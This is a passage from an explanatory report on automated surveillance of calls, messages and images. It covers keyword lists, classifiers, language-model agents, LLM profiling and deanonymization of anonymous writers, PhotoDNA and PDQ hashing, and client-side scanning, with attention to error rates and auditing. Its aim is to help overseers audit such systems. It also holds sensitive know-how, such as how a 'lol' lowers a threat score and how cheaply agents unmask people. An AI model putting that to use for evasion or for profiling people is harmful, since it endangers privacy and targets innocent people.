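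People who know the language and dialect should then write the reference transcripts without seeing the machine's version, which could influence what they hear. Two should work separately, with a third to settle differences, and all should be free to mark a passage as inaudible. Barański and colleagues' arbitrator marked 14 per cent of their examples as inaudible. Even careful references contain mistakes. Beck and colleagues had professional transcribers and several rounds of checking, but when they rechecked the 10 per cent of passages that seemed most doubtful, about 40 per cent of those needed small corrections.

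The overseer can then work out the word error rate for each group and, separately, how often the system got names, numbers and negations right. In the sentence about Karim, the system got the only name and the only negation wrong, which the 16.7 per cent error rate does not show. Added negations count as errors too, because they can reverse a statement just as lost ones can. Names, numbers and negations are rare, so the sample must be large enough to contain many of them. As a rule of thumb, an overseer who finds no errors in 300 negations can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. If the overseer finds no errors in only 30, the true rate could still be as high as 10 per cent.

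For translated calls, a bilingual reviewer should work from the audio and check whether each translated sentence keeps the original meaning, with the same separate counts. For diarization, the useful figure is the number of sentences the system assigned to the wrong speaker. Voice matching needs two figures, missed matches and false matches, both measured on telephone recordings at the threshold the agency uses. All of these tests need repeating when the vendor updates the software, as the South African speakers' results with Whisper show.

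## Searching and sorting text with keywords, classifiers and language models

Software can process a transcribed call in much the same way as an email or a chat message. To pick out the few items worth a person's time, agencies and companies use keyword lists, trained classifiers, search by meaning and language models, often in combination. Each method makes its own kind of mistake, so an overseer needs to know which one flagged an item.

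An invented message shows the differences. Suppose police have intercepted a cocaine dealer's messages and want to find drug sales and threats of violence. He writes to a customer: "Got 2 tickets for Friday, same price as last time. Be late again and I'll murder you lol." He and his customers say "tickets" when they mean bags of cocaine, and the threat is a joke. An ideal system would flag the message as a drug sale but not as a threat.

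### Keyword lists

Keyword search relies on an index like the one at the back of a book. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note on AI in Section 702 surveillance, describes this index as a list of terms and, for each term, a list of the documents that contain it. To find "murder", the software looks up one entry instead of reading the whole archive. Monitoring new messages is even simpler, because the software only has to compare each one with a fixed list of words.

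A list of threatening words would probably include "murder", so the software flags the seller's joke. It misses the sale because "tickets", the seller's slang for the drugs, is not on the drugs list. An investigator who learned the slang could add it, but would then receive every message that mentions concert, train or parking tickets. *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023), which describes a tool for searching seized phones, notes that criminals often use coded language to hamper investigators.

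Keyword search still works well for exact terms such as a phone number or a rare surname. Repeating a search on the same archive gives the same result, so an auditor can check it and see why each message matched. Keyword search misses messages in which the sender or the transcription software wrote the word differently. For example, a search for "Karim" won't find a call in which the software transcribed the name as "Karen".

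The most complete public evidence on keyword monitoring of real messages comes from banks, because regulators expect them to check what their staff write for market abuse, such as insider dealing. *The 2024 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2024), by the conference and research company 1LoD, found that every bank that answered still used keyword lists, which the industry calls lexicons. Most said their alerts were "overwhelmingly false positives", and one participant asked of message monitoring, "how much have we really found?" The average bank had 130 people monitoring the trades and messages of 11,840 staff, and about four in five of those 130 reviewed alerts every day.

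A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* draws on interviews at 16 financial firms. One large firm scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and raised alerts on 0.1 per cent of them, or roughly 5,500. Interviewees put their "false positive rates" above 90 per cent, and some as high as 99. They evidently meant the share of alerts that turned out to be false, which makes precision between 1 and 10 per cent. In the strict sense, the false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages wrongly flagged, which can't be much more than 0.1 per cent at a firm that flags only 0.1 per cent of its messages.

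In interviews commissioned by Saifr, reviewers and managers said they spent 40 to 60 per cent of their time on alerts that came to nothing. Saifr sells to this market and benefits if the older systems look bad, but an earlier survey also suggests that many alerts come to nothing. According to Informa Connect, 17 banks in 2019 were raising 11 million alerts a year on trades and messages in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and sent regulators about one report for every 12,000 alerts. Some of the other alerts may have led to a warning or a dismissal inside the bank, so the ratio probably understates their value.

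### Trained classifiers

A classifier gives each message a score. To build one, people label thousands of example messages as, say, "threat" or "no threat", and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, each word has a weight. The software adds the weights of the words in a message to a starting value, and converts the sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1:

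Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose training has set the starting value at −2.0 and given "murder" a weight of +3.0, "you" +0.2, "late" −0.4 and "lol" −1.8, with the other words at zero. The seller's message then adds up to −1.0, which gives a score of 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier correctly does not flag it as a threat. Without "lol", the score would have been 0.69 and the software would have flagged him. A man making a real threat could avoid the flag by adding "lol". A second classifier, trained to find drug sales, would probably miss the drug sale in this message, because "tickets" would have referred to actual tickets in nearly all its training examples.

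More elaborate classifiers start from a model already trained on a lot of ordinary text, which can use the words around each word as context. The best-documented one in police use comes from the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), a government laboratory. In April 2020, French investigators began copying messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals, and sharing them with the Dutch police. The French intercepted at least 25 million messages, too many for people to read in time to prevent murders.

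Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* describes how the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) built a model to detect threats in messages. NFI staff had already trained a neural network on web pages and newspaper articles, and then on suspected criminals' messages, to recognise talk about drugs. For threats, they listed signal words, including "sleep", "dolls" and "disappear", and gathered tens of thousands of sentences containing them. Police officers labelled sentences as threatening or harmless so that the model could learn when "sleep" meant killing. The model scores each message from 0 to 1, and a person decides whether to act. Because the team chose the sentences by their signal words, the model may be weaker on threats that use none of them.

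By July 2020, the Dutch police had warned 22 people that they were in danger. NFI's *Threat to Life*, a conference abstract, reports that dozens of potential victims were warned and protected. The model was still in use in December 2025, according to the entry *Threat To Life model* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry states that the model can miss threats and raise false alarms, but it gives no error rates, and the field for an impact assessment is empty. NFI (2026) states in its annual report for 2025 that its AI is scientifically validated for forensic use and that an expert checks its output.

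The warnings are good evidence that the model helped to find real threats, but weak evidence that simpler methods would have missed them. The UK's National Crime Agency, which used keyword searches, its own software and analysts instead of the Dutch model, said it had prevented 200 threats to life by the same month. The two countries had different numbers of users and counted different things, so the totals can't be used to rank the methods. Two other figures would be more useful to a judge: how many messages the Dutch team opened for each real threat, and how many threats found in other ways had received a low score. EncroChat was also an unusually favourable place to look, since so many of its users were criminals. On an ordinary phone network, the same model would produce many more false alarms for each real threat.

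Researchers have published many error rates for detecting grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them sexually. *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming* (Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of up to 26 studies. The table shows three of the methods. A random forest combines many decision trees, a support vector machine looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, and a multilayer perceptron is a small neural network. The last column is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The researchers pooled each column separately, so the formula doesn't exactly reproduce the F1 scores shown.

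| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99 | 25 | 0.30 |
| Support vector machine | 86 | 74 | 0.79 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 81 | 78 | 0.79 |

A company selling the random forest could advertise that 99 per cent of its flags are right without telling buyers that it misses three groomers in four. The 99 per cent figure also comes from only four studies. Results varied widely even within one method, with F1 scores for the support vector machine ranging from 0.47 to 0.98. Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues found that almost all of the variation came from differences between the studies, such as their data and design, and hardly any from chance. A pooled average therefore poorly predicts how well a method will work on any particular service.

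The data are a bigger problem, because most studies used PAN12, Perverted Justice or both, and the "child" in these collections' grooming chats is an adult decoy. A decoy has a reason to keep the conversation going and let the other person incriminate himself, while a real child may change the subject, stop replying or move to another app. The PAN12 conversations also date from before 2012. The figures therefore show how well software recognises old conversations with decoys, and they are not estimates of recall on children's messages today.

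### Search by meaning

Keyword lists need the right word and classifiers need labelled examples. Search by meaning needs neither. A model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the text, so that similar meanings can be found without shared words. The software stores the embeddings in an index. When an analyst types a query, it converts the query in the same way and ranks the messages by how close their numbers are, usually with the cosine similarity:

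Similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query "selling drugs" becomes (0.9, 0.4), the message "two grams for you tomorrow" becomes (0.8, 0.5) and the seller's message becomes (0.3, 0.9). The similarity between the query and the message about grams is 0.99, although they have no word in common. For the seller's message it is 0.67, and thousands of harmless messages in a large archive might rank above it. The seller's message would probably rank high for a query about threats to kill, because the literal meaning of "I'll murder you" is close to a threat.

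The analyst could do better by using a known deal as the query. If police had caught the man selling "3 tickets for Saturday", a search for similar messages would bring up Friday's sale, along with messages from anyone selling concert tickets.

Unlike a keyword search, an embedding search always returns a nearest result, even if the archive contains nothing relevant, so someone has to read the top results to tell whether they are relevant. The ranking can also change when the agency replaces the embedding model, so an auditor who repeats an old query may get a different list.

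Search engines commonly combine the results of both kinds of search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that tools recently approved for the NSA and the CIA probably work in a similar way. It infers this from heavily redacted documents, which do indicate that the CIA tool processes data as it arrives. Such software analyses every message before anyone types a query, and courts and legislators have not settled whether that analysis legally counts as a search.

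Embeddings alone can miss most true matches when mistakes must be rare. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, with their LinkedIn profiles. When they set the threshold so that 99 per cent of the matches were right, embeddings found 4.4 per cent of the people. Adding a language model to compare the best candidates raised that to 45.1 per cent.

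### Language models

A language model can process a whole conversation at once. Given three months of the seller's messages, it might detect that he has "tickets" every Friday but never mentions an event, and that a customer once asked for half a ticket. It could then infer that the tickets are drugs, and it would probably also recognise the joke. On this message it does best of the four methods. But the same reasoning could mistake a man who resells football tickets every weekend for a drug dealer, since "half a ticket" may mean a child's ticket.

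Language models still struggle with coded language when they have little information to interpret it. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and Madhyastha, 2025) tested eight models on six tasks involving the private vocabulary of two extremist platforms. General-purpose models could not consistently detect or decode it. Adapting the models to the subject and writing specialised instructions improved the results significantly. Newer models probably do better, but groups invent new words, so an agency needs to test its model on the slang in its own cases.

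The simplest way for agencies and companies to use a language model is to ask it to summarize one conversation. The summary can mislead even if it invents nothing. For example, "He offered two tickets and threatened to kill the customer for lateness" is close to what the seller wrote, but it leaves out that he was joking.

The model can also answer questions about a whole archive. Most archives are too large for a model to process at once, so a search picks out passages and the model writes its answer from those. If the search misses the seller's messages, the model may report no sign of drug dealing, and the person who asked cannot tell that answer from one based on a thorough reading.

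An agent plans its own work. If an analyst tells it to map the seller's customers, it might search for "tickets", read the results, look up each person who replied and then search those people's messages for other sellers. This is a good way to work out what slang means. But the agent also chooses whose messages to open next, so a single instruction can lead it to read hundreds of people's conversations.

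Banks are among the first to report results. One firm interviewed for A-Team Insight's white paper cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a language model. A-Team Insight's article doesn't give the number of genuine problems among the 884,000 alerts removed. If 2 per cent of the original alerts were genuine, that would be 18,000, more than the new system raised in total. The firm may have lost nothing, because many alerts can concern the same conduct, but it would have to check a sample of the removed alerts to show this. False alerts were still the top-rated challenge in a more recent 1LoD survey, with 52 per cent calling them highly significant, CPA Practice Advisor reports in *AI Is Cutting Financial Risk Management Costs*.

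The consultancy Capco, which builds such tools, recommends a different use in its *Surveillance Newsletter* (2026). When an employee is already under investigation or has set off several alerts, a model can review a much larger set of that person's messages and find breaches that the standard system missed. This is a good use of the technology because breaches should be more common among such employees than among staff in general. But if a few false alerts are enough to open all of an employee's messages to the model, they can do far more harm than wasting a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

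### Asking who fits a description

Traditional monitoring starts from a name, a phone number or a search word. With embeddings and language models, an analyst can start from a description and search for people who fit it. An analyst investigating smuggling might ask, "Who in this archive works at the port and is short of money?" The system could find a match from a remark about night shifts on the cranes and another about a late rent payment, even if nobody wrote "port" or "debt".

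A question that describes people instead of naming them screens everyone in the collection to find a few. An overseer reading the query log would see no names, because the names of the people affected appear only in the results. Israeli army sources described something similar when they said that software gave commanders lists of Palestinians who had expressed anger at the occupation. In the United States, one of the most popular proposals for reforming Section 702 would require a warrant to search for Americans' information, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. But an analyst who searches by description may not know whether the search will return Americans until the results appear.

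*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested software that infers personal traits from someone's posts. The researchers used 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users and removed comments that directly gave away the answer. The software got the user's sex right 88.5 per cent of the time and age 80.8 per cent of the time, counting an age range as correct if it included the true age. On invented users it was right 86.7 per cent of the time across eight traits, including income, occupation and place of birth. The underlying model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

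Conversations with chatbots also reveal a lot about the user. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 240 synthetic conversations, in which a model inferred an average of nine traits per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3 per cent of the time. Its first guesses were slightly more accurate for demographic and economic traits (80.4 per cent) than for mental health (74.6 per cent). Traits may be easier to infer from synthetic conversations than from real ones, since a program that invents a character tends to include clear clues.

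A model's accuracy on single traits overstates its accuracy on a description that combines several. If a model is right 85 per cent of the time on each of three traits, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right for only 61 per cent of people. Some mistakes come from confusing the writer with a relative, as when a model infers that a woman writing about her mother's chemotherapy has cancer herself. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of what a model can guess from one outgoing message, instructs the model to distinguish the writer from relatives and to leave a guess blank when it has none. An agency could sensibly require the same.

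Software can also work out who an anonymous writer is. Lermen and colleagues took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, had a language model summarise each person's posts, and removed names and other direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name in most of the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a second experiment, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI. The researchers judged that it got nine right and two wrong, though they could not fully verify those matches.

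People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say they are much easier to identify than most anonymous users. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to other people. Even if it does, a smaller share of the names would be correct, because fewer of the writers could be traced. Suppose an agency runs the agent on 1,000 anonymous writers, of whom only 100 can be traced at all. If it identifies 67 per cent of those 100 and, as in the experiment, names the wrong person for 7.4 per cent of all the writers, it produces 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones, so more than half of the people it names did not write the messages.

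### How the failures show in an audit

Missed coded talk is the hardest failure to find, because it leaves no alert for anyone to examine. A system can appear to work while missing whole categories of conduct. *Market Watch 79*, a newsletter from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, describes a firm whose software for monitoring trades had been faulty since it was designed. For years the software produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator, and the firm took this as proof that it worked. The compliance team discovered the fault only when trading staff reported a suspicious case that the software had not flagged.

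Banks that look for money laundering have a partial remedy. Staff read a sample of cases that scored just under the threshold, which Deloitte's *The State of Financial Crime Model Risk Management* calls "below-the-line testing". This shows whether the threshold is too high, but it won't catch a message like the seller's if the drug classifier scored it close to zero. Reading a random sample of all unflagged messages is fairer but much less efficient. If reviewers at the bank with 5.5 million messages a day read 3,000 unflagged ones and found nothing wrong, the rule of thumb for samples with no errors implies that up to 0.1 per cent of the rest could still be bad. That is about 5,500 messages a day, as many as the system flags.

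A better test is to plant realistic messages written by people who know the current slang. The auditor runs them through the system with ordinary traffic and counts how many of the planted messages it flags. The writers should not have seen the keyword list or the training examples. Repeating the test every few months with new slang shows whether the system is falling behind.

Irony usually causes false flags that reviewers close within seconds. An auditor can test how a system handles it by scoring the same message with and without its "lol" or emoji. A large change in the score means that the system depends on a marker people often omit. Call transcripts need particular care because they lose the tone of voice that made a joke obvious. Vysotska, Yatsyshyn and colleagues, in *Information technology for automatic detection of calls for terrorist acts*, combine a list of trigger words with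 a trained classifier to find both calls for terrorism and hidden sarcasm. The labels are a weak point in any design. CREST's *Linguistic threat assessment challenges and opportunities* points out that researchers working with extremist forums don't know which writers went on to commit violence. A classifier trained on such posts learns which ones looked dangerous to the person labelling them.

Dialect causes errors that fall mostly on one group of people. In Britain, someone who "could murder a curry" is hungry, but a system trained on American messages might score that as a threat. Overall precision can look acceptable while one community receives most of the false flags. The auditor should therefore calculate precision and recall separately for each dialect and language, using reviewers who speak it. According to the Dutch register entry, the threat model has to adapt to street language,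 which is part of this problem.

When a conversation changes topic, software can misjudge it by dividing it in the wrong place. Bank systems often score each message alone, and every press of the enter key makes a new message, so a harmless line can set off an alert when the lines around it would have explained it. Software that scores a whole conversation at once can miss two lines about a bribe among two hundred about football. An auditor can test for these errors by taking conversations known to contain something important, dividing them at different points and scoring them again. If the flags change, the result depends partly on where the conversation was divided.

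A summary can add facts that are not in the messages or omit important ones, so checking it takes two tests. To find additions, a reviewer traces each statement back to a message. Software that cites its sources makes this quicker, but the cited messages may not support the statement. In Khan and colleagues' test on Reddit users, the software could link 98.8 per cent of its inferences to particular posts. When GPT-4o, which had made the inferences, checked the correct ones, it judged that the cited posts supported only 69.4 per cent of them. In a separate check, human reviewers rated the cited posts as supportive 85 per cent of the time, but they gave the same rating to 33 per cent of posts chosen at random. To find omissions, a reviewer has to read the original conversation first, write down the important facts and only then look at the summary. Agencies do not appear to have published error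 rates for summaries of intercepted conversations, so an overseer should ask for this test before relying on the summaries.

The auditor should also check whether the system read everything it was meant to. Khan and colleagues compared their software with an agent called AutoProfiler, which completed its work for only 144 of the 208 Reddit users. It failed mostly on people with long histories, who might be the people of most interest in an investigation, and a report on "everyone in the archive" would leave them out. Answers can vary too. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot the same questions on different days and got different answers. The agency should therefore keep the original question, the model version, the passages it retrieved and the answer it gave.

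Finally, a vendor may have tested a system on data with a far higher proportion of bad messages than real traffic contains. Suppose a vendor tests a grooming detector on 1,000 conversations, half of them grooming. It catches 370 of the 500 and wrongly flags 60 of the others, which gives a recall of 74 per cent and a precision of 86 per cent, the same as the support vector machine in the meta-analysis. Now a messaging service runs the same software on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are grooming. It catches 74 and, at the same false-positive rate of 12 per cent, wrongly flags 11,988, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. An auditor would find a wide gap between the precision in the sales documents and the share of live flags that reviewers uphold, and can often predict this gap by asking what proportion of the test conversations were bad.

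## Matching and classifying images and video

Software can check a photograph or video in a private message against a list of images that people have already examined, or it can judge an image that nobody has examined before. For example, a lookup can find an abuse photograph that police catalogued in 2015. A new photograph cannot be on any list, so software has to estimate what it shows from the image alone. Public debate about scanning messages for child abuse often treats the two methods as a single technology with a single accuracy figure.

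In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, Wilde (2026) argues that the law should treat matching known material and classifying new material separately. Testers can measure a matching system's errors because they know which pictures are on the list. For new material they have no known answers to check against, so Wilde concludes that nobody can establish a detector's accuracy before it goes into use. That seems right, though reviewers can measure precision afterwards by checking the flagged pictures. Measuring recall would mean looking through an enormous random sample of private photographs.

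### How hash matching works

Exact hashes, the simplest kind, use an algorithm such as MD5 to turn a file into a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes. They almost never match the wrong file, but they miss copies that a messaging app has compressed. Perceptual hashes can catch these copies because they give similar codes to pictures that look alike.

The computer scientist Hany Farid helped Microsoft to develop PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that companies most often use to find known abuse images. Farid, in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, explains the idea with a toy hash made of a picture's average red, green and blue. A photograph of a welder has the hash (92, 88, 73). A slightly altered copy might have (91, 88, 73), and a photograph of a sunflower has (155, 153, 17). The software measures how far apart two hashes are:

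Distance = √[(r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

The copy is at a distance of 1 from the original and the sunflower is at about 106, so a threshold of 10 would match only the copy. Here a low number means a close match, so raising the threshold makes the system less strict. The toy hash would be useless in practice because many unrelated pictures have the same average colours.

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full method. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, gives the likely steps:

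1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides this tiny picture into 36 overlapping squares.
3. In each square it measures how much the brightness rises and falls, both across and down. This gives four numbers per square, or 144 in all.
4. It calculates the distance between these 144 numbers and each entry on the list, and reports a match if the distance is below the threshold.

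PhotoDNA tolerates resizing because its first step shrinks every image to 26 by 26 pixels. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide and a copy 400 pixels wide become nearly the same picture. Compression mostly damages fine detail, which the shrinking removes anyway. The software's tolerance also depends on the threshold. When Steinebach resized and recompressed 2,000 photographs, PhotoDNA matched 43 to 46 per cent of them to their originals at a threshold of 50, and 73 to 75 per cent at a threshold of 75.

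Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes the release of PDQ, a free alternative. According to the documentation for imghash, a software library that includes it, PDQ shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels, removes its colour and blurs it. It then breaks the picture down into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and keeps the 256 coarsest. It records a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each that is weaker. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their ones and zeros differ.

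Coarse patterns survive resizing, but unrelated pictures can share them. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images, reports false matches from pHash, an older and shorter hash on which Facebook based PDQ. pHash gave nearly identical hashes to different pictures of horizontal stripes, and also to pictures of a bee, a bird and a motocross rider, each small against a plain background. PDQ's longer hash should produce fewer false matches. Still, these examples suggest that false matches cluster on certain kinds of picture, and that an auditor's test set without those kinds will make a system look more accurate than it is.

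The software can check a video by comparing frames taken at intervals with the list, as Farid told Fairbrother (2021) in *Safeguarding Podcast*. A three-minute video at 30 frames a second has 5,400 frames, so checking every thirtieth frame means comparing 180. A match on one frame is weak evidence about the rest of the video. For example, a news report that includes two seconds of a terrorist's film could match a list of terrorist videos.

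People can alter images to avoid a match or trigger a false one, so a reviewer needs to look at the image itself.

### The "1 in 50 billion" figure

Supporters of scanning often cite a false-match rate of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) repeats this figure for "some tools" and links to testimony that Farid gave to a US House committee in October 2019. In that testimony, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) gives PhotoDNA "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but cites no test and explains no method.

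The figure predates the testimony. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) quotes a list of requirements that Farid, Microsoft and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) drew up in 2008. The software was to wrongly classify no more than one image in 50 billion as child pornography, and to classify at least 99 per cent of such images correctly. This target had become an expectation in 2019, and by 2023 a Commission report was describing it as an estimate "based on testing", although apparently no one had published a test. Steinebach attributes a rival figure of less than 1 in a trillion to an NCMEC study. That figure is no better documented, and Steinebach suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

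It is also unclear whether the figure is an error rate per image or per pair of images. The 2008 requirement was about images, but in 2021 Farid described the figure as a measure of how well PhotoDNA tells two different images apart. If a service checks a billion pictures a day and PhotoDNA wrongly flags one picture in 50 billion, the service gets one false match every 50 days. If PhotoDNA instead wrongly matches one pair in 50 billion, and the service compares each picture with the nine million hashes that NCMEC has shared, it gets about 180,000 false matches a day.

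Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, two cryptographers at KU Leuven, have run the most useful public test. They used leaked code and say their results are accurate for the version now in use. They compared 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with one another, about 20 billion pairs. Microsoft does not disclose its threshold, so they used two thresholds recommended in earlier research.

| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
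|---|---|---|
| False matches | 1 | 32 |
| Pairs compared for each false match | 20 billion | 640 million |
| Similar pictures missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is many orders of magnitude above Farid's figure of 1 in 50 billion. But they count the share of photographs that match any other photograph in the collection, which grows with the size of the collection. At the stricter threshold, the rate per pair of photographs is close to Farid's figure, although it rests on a single false match, which is too little to establish a rate. At the looser threshold, the rate per pair is about 80 times higher. Farid's figure may therefore be roughly right for pairs of photographs at a strict threshold, but badly misleading about the chance that an uploaded photograph will be falsely matched.

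The cryptographers chose faces because abuse images often contain them, but celebrity portraits look more alike than most photographs do, which may have led to more false matches. PhotoDNA produced no false matches on a separate set of pictures without people. The miss rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted some photographs with nearly the same pose as copies. They are still far above the 1 per cent that the 2008 requirement allowed.

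Even a correct figure for false matches would not show a court what share of flags are wrong, which companies have put at about 1 per cent or less for matching known images. The figure also rests on the assumption that every picture on the list belongs there. A correct match identifies a file, but it may not lead to the right person. According to Wilde, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. Others had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material.

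### Judging pictures that nobody has examined

Developers train an image classifier on labelled pictures, just as they train a text classifier on labelled messages. The strongest reason to use one is that it can find new abuse, including abuse that is still going on, because it does not rely on a list of known images.

Few developers publish error rates with a description of the test set. Wilde reports one of the clearest recent figures: internal research by the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors' cybercrime unit found false-positive rates of 5 to 7 per cent on seized material. The developers had tuned these research systems to miss as little as possible. On a seized phone with 20,000 innocent photographs, they would wrongly flag between 1,000 and 1,400. Officers may accept that, since they might otherwise have to look at all 20,000. The same rates would be disastrous for private messages.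 LinkedIn told the European Commission that it processed over 22 million images from the EU in 2024 and identified one as child abuse. A classifier with these error rates would have wrongly flagged between 1.1 and 1.5 million.

Wilde says that such classifiers flag babies in nappies and also flowers. Nappy photographs partly resemble the images the classifier is meant to find, and better training examples might help it tell them apart. Flagging flowers suggests that the classifier relies on some colour or texture that happened to be common in the abuse images it was trained on, so its developers may not be able to predict what else it will flag. EDRi (2023), a European network of digital rights groups, points out that reports to NCMEC have included pictures of children on a beach and images that teenagers sent each other voluntarily. Whether those pictures are evidence of a crime depends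 on who took them, who sent them and why, which the images themselves may not show, so better software cannot settle every case.

Companies are expanding their use of classifiers anyway. The chat service Discord built one on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to associate pictures with text, and shared it with other companies for free. The European Commission reports that Discord's classifier detected both known and new abuse images "with positive results" but gives no error rate. *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, by the children's rights organisation CRIN, found that the Commission's earlier impact assessment also gave no false-positive rate for the classifier made by the non-profit Thorn. A legislator should not accept "positive results" as evidence without knowing the classifier's threshold and what was in the test set.

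Restricting where classifiers may run is one way to limit the harm. In November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom finalised rules that require large platforms to look for previously unseen abuse images only in content that users share publicly, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

### Text in pictures, faces and descriptions

People often send words as pictures, such as a screenshot of a chat or a photograph of a handwritten address. Software finds the areas that contain writing, recognises the characters, and passes the text to the same keyword lists and classifiers that check ordinary messages. If the software gets 99 per cent of characters right and its mistakes are independent, it will copy a 22-character bank account number correctly only about 80 per cent of the time. An investigator should therefore check any number or name against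 the picture before acting on it.

Unlike hash matching, face matching looks for the same person in different pictures. It compares lists of numbers, as voice matching does. ITIF (2019), an American technology think tank, distinguishes confirming that two pictures show the same person (one-to-one) from searching a whole database for a face (one-to-many). Checking whether a caller on a video call is a named suspect is one-to-one, while searching police photographs for a stranger's face from the same call is one-to-many and far riskier. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of 10 million photographs will return about ten wrong people, whether or not the database includes the right person.

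A false match can do serious harm even if the police never make an arrest. Guliani (2019) told a US House committee that after the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, face recognition software wrongly linked a Brown University student to the attacks, and she received death threats after her photograph spread online. That year, congressional auditors found that the Justice Department had not measured how often the FBI's face-matching tool produced false positives, Quartz reported. Face matching has improved since then, but a good score on a public test set doesn't show how often a search of an agency's own database, using a blurred frame from a video call, returns the wrong person.

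Vision-language models go further and describe images in words. They convert a picture into numbers that a language model can process along with text, so an analyst can ask a question about a photograph or search thousands of them by typing "a boat at night". A model might describe a photograph of a kitchen as "two plastic bags of white powder beside a digital scale". That description could be accurate but misleading if the sender is baking bread. The wording of a question can also influence the answer, as when an analyst asks "What weapon is he holding?" without first establishing that the man has one.

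Software that monitors video calls often examines only some of the frames, so it can miss things that appear briefly. If it examines one frame every ten seconds, it has a 30 per cent chance of catching something a caller holds up for three seconds. If it also describes a caller as "nervous", that claim about emotion needs separate evidence.

Agencies do not appear to have published error rates for software's descriptions of intercepted pictures or calls. An overseer can test these descriptions much like summaries, by having people describe a sample first and then counting the objects that the software added or left out. The test should also include asking the software about things that are not in the picture.

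### Scanning on the user's device

End-to-end encryption prevents a company from checking pictures on its servers. Client-side scanning moves the check to the user's phone. When someone attaches a photograph, the phone calculates its hash and compares it with a list before encrypting the message. If the hash matches, the app could block the picture or report the sender. Farid proposed a variation in 2019, in which the phone would send the hash alongside the encrypted picture and the company would compare it with the list.

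Farid told Congress that a PhotoDNA hash would reveal no details about the picture. Later research has weakened that claim. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite work that partly reconstructed pictures from their hashes, though Steinebach asks whether such reconstructions come more from the hash or from the pictures used to train the reconstruction program.

Supporters can point to a sharp fall in detection. Reports to NCMEC dropped from 35.9 million in 2023 to 19.9 million in 2024. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 to 344,000. NCMEC attributes the drop partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. Farid also stresses that victims have to live with knowing that pictures of their abuse are still circulating. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, argues that matching known images works and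 protects privacy, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the EU negotiations. On false matches, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection replies that speed cameras and airport scanners make mistakes too, and that societies handle this with procedures that protect the innocent.

Farid compares scanning for abuse images with the virus scans that mail services already run on every attachment. The comparison shows that automatic checks are familiar, but it leaves out that a virus scan protects the recipient and does not report the sender to the police.

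The security objection to client-side scanning is that it puts a search tool on everyone's phone, including those of people under no suspicion. According to the Chinese-language account, cryptographers and security researchers concluded in a 2021 paper that it amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel add that a company cannot keep the design secret once it is on every phone, which makes the system easier to attack. They also warn that governments could extend the search to political dissent or use it to identify whistleblowers and journalists.

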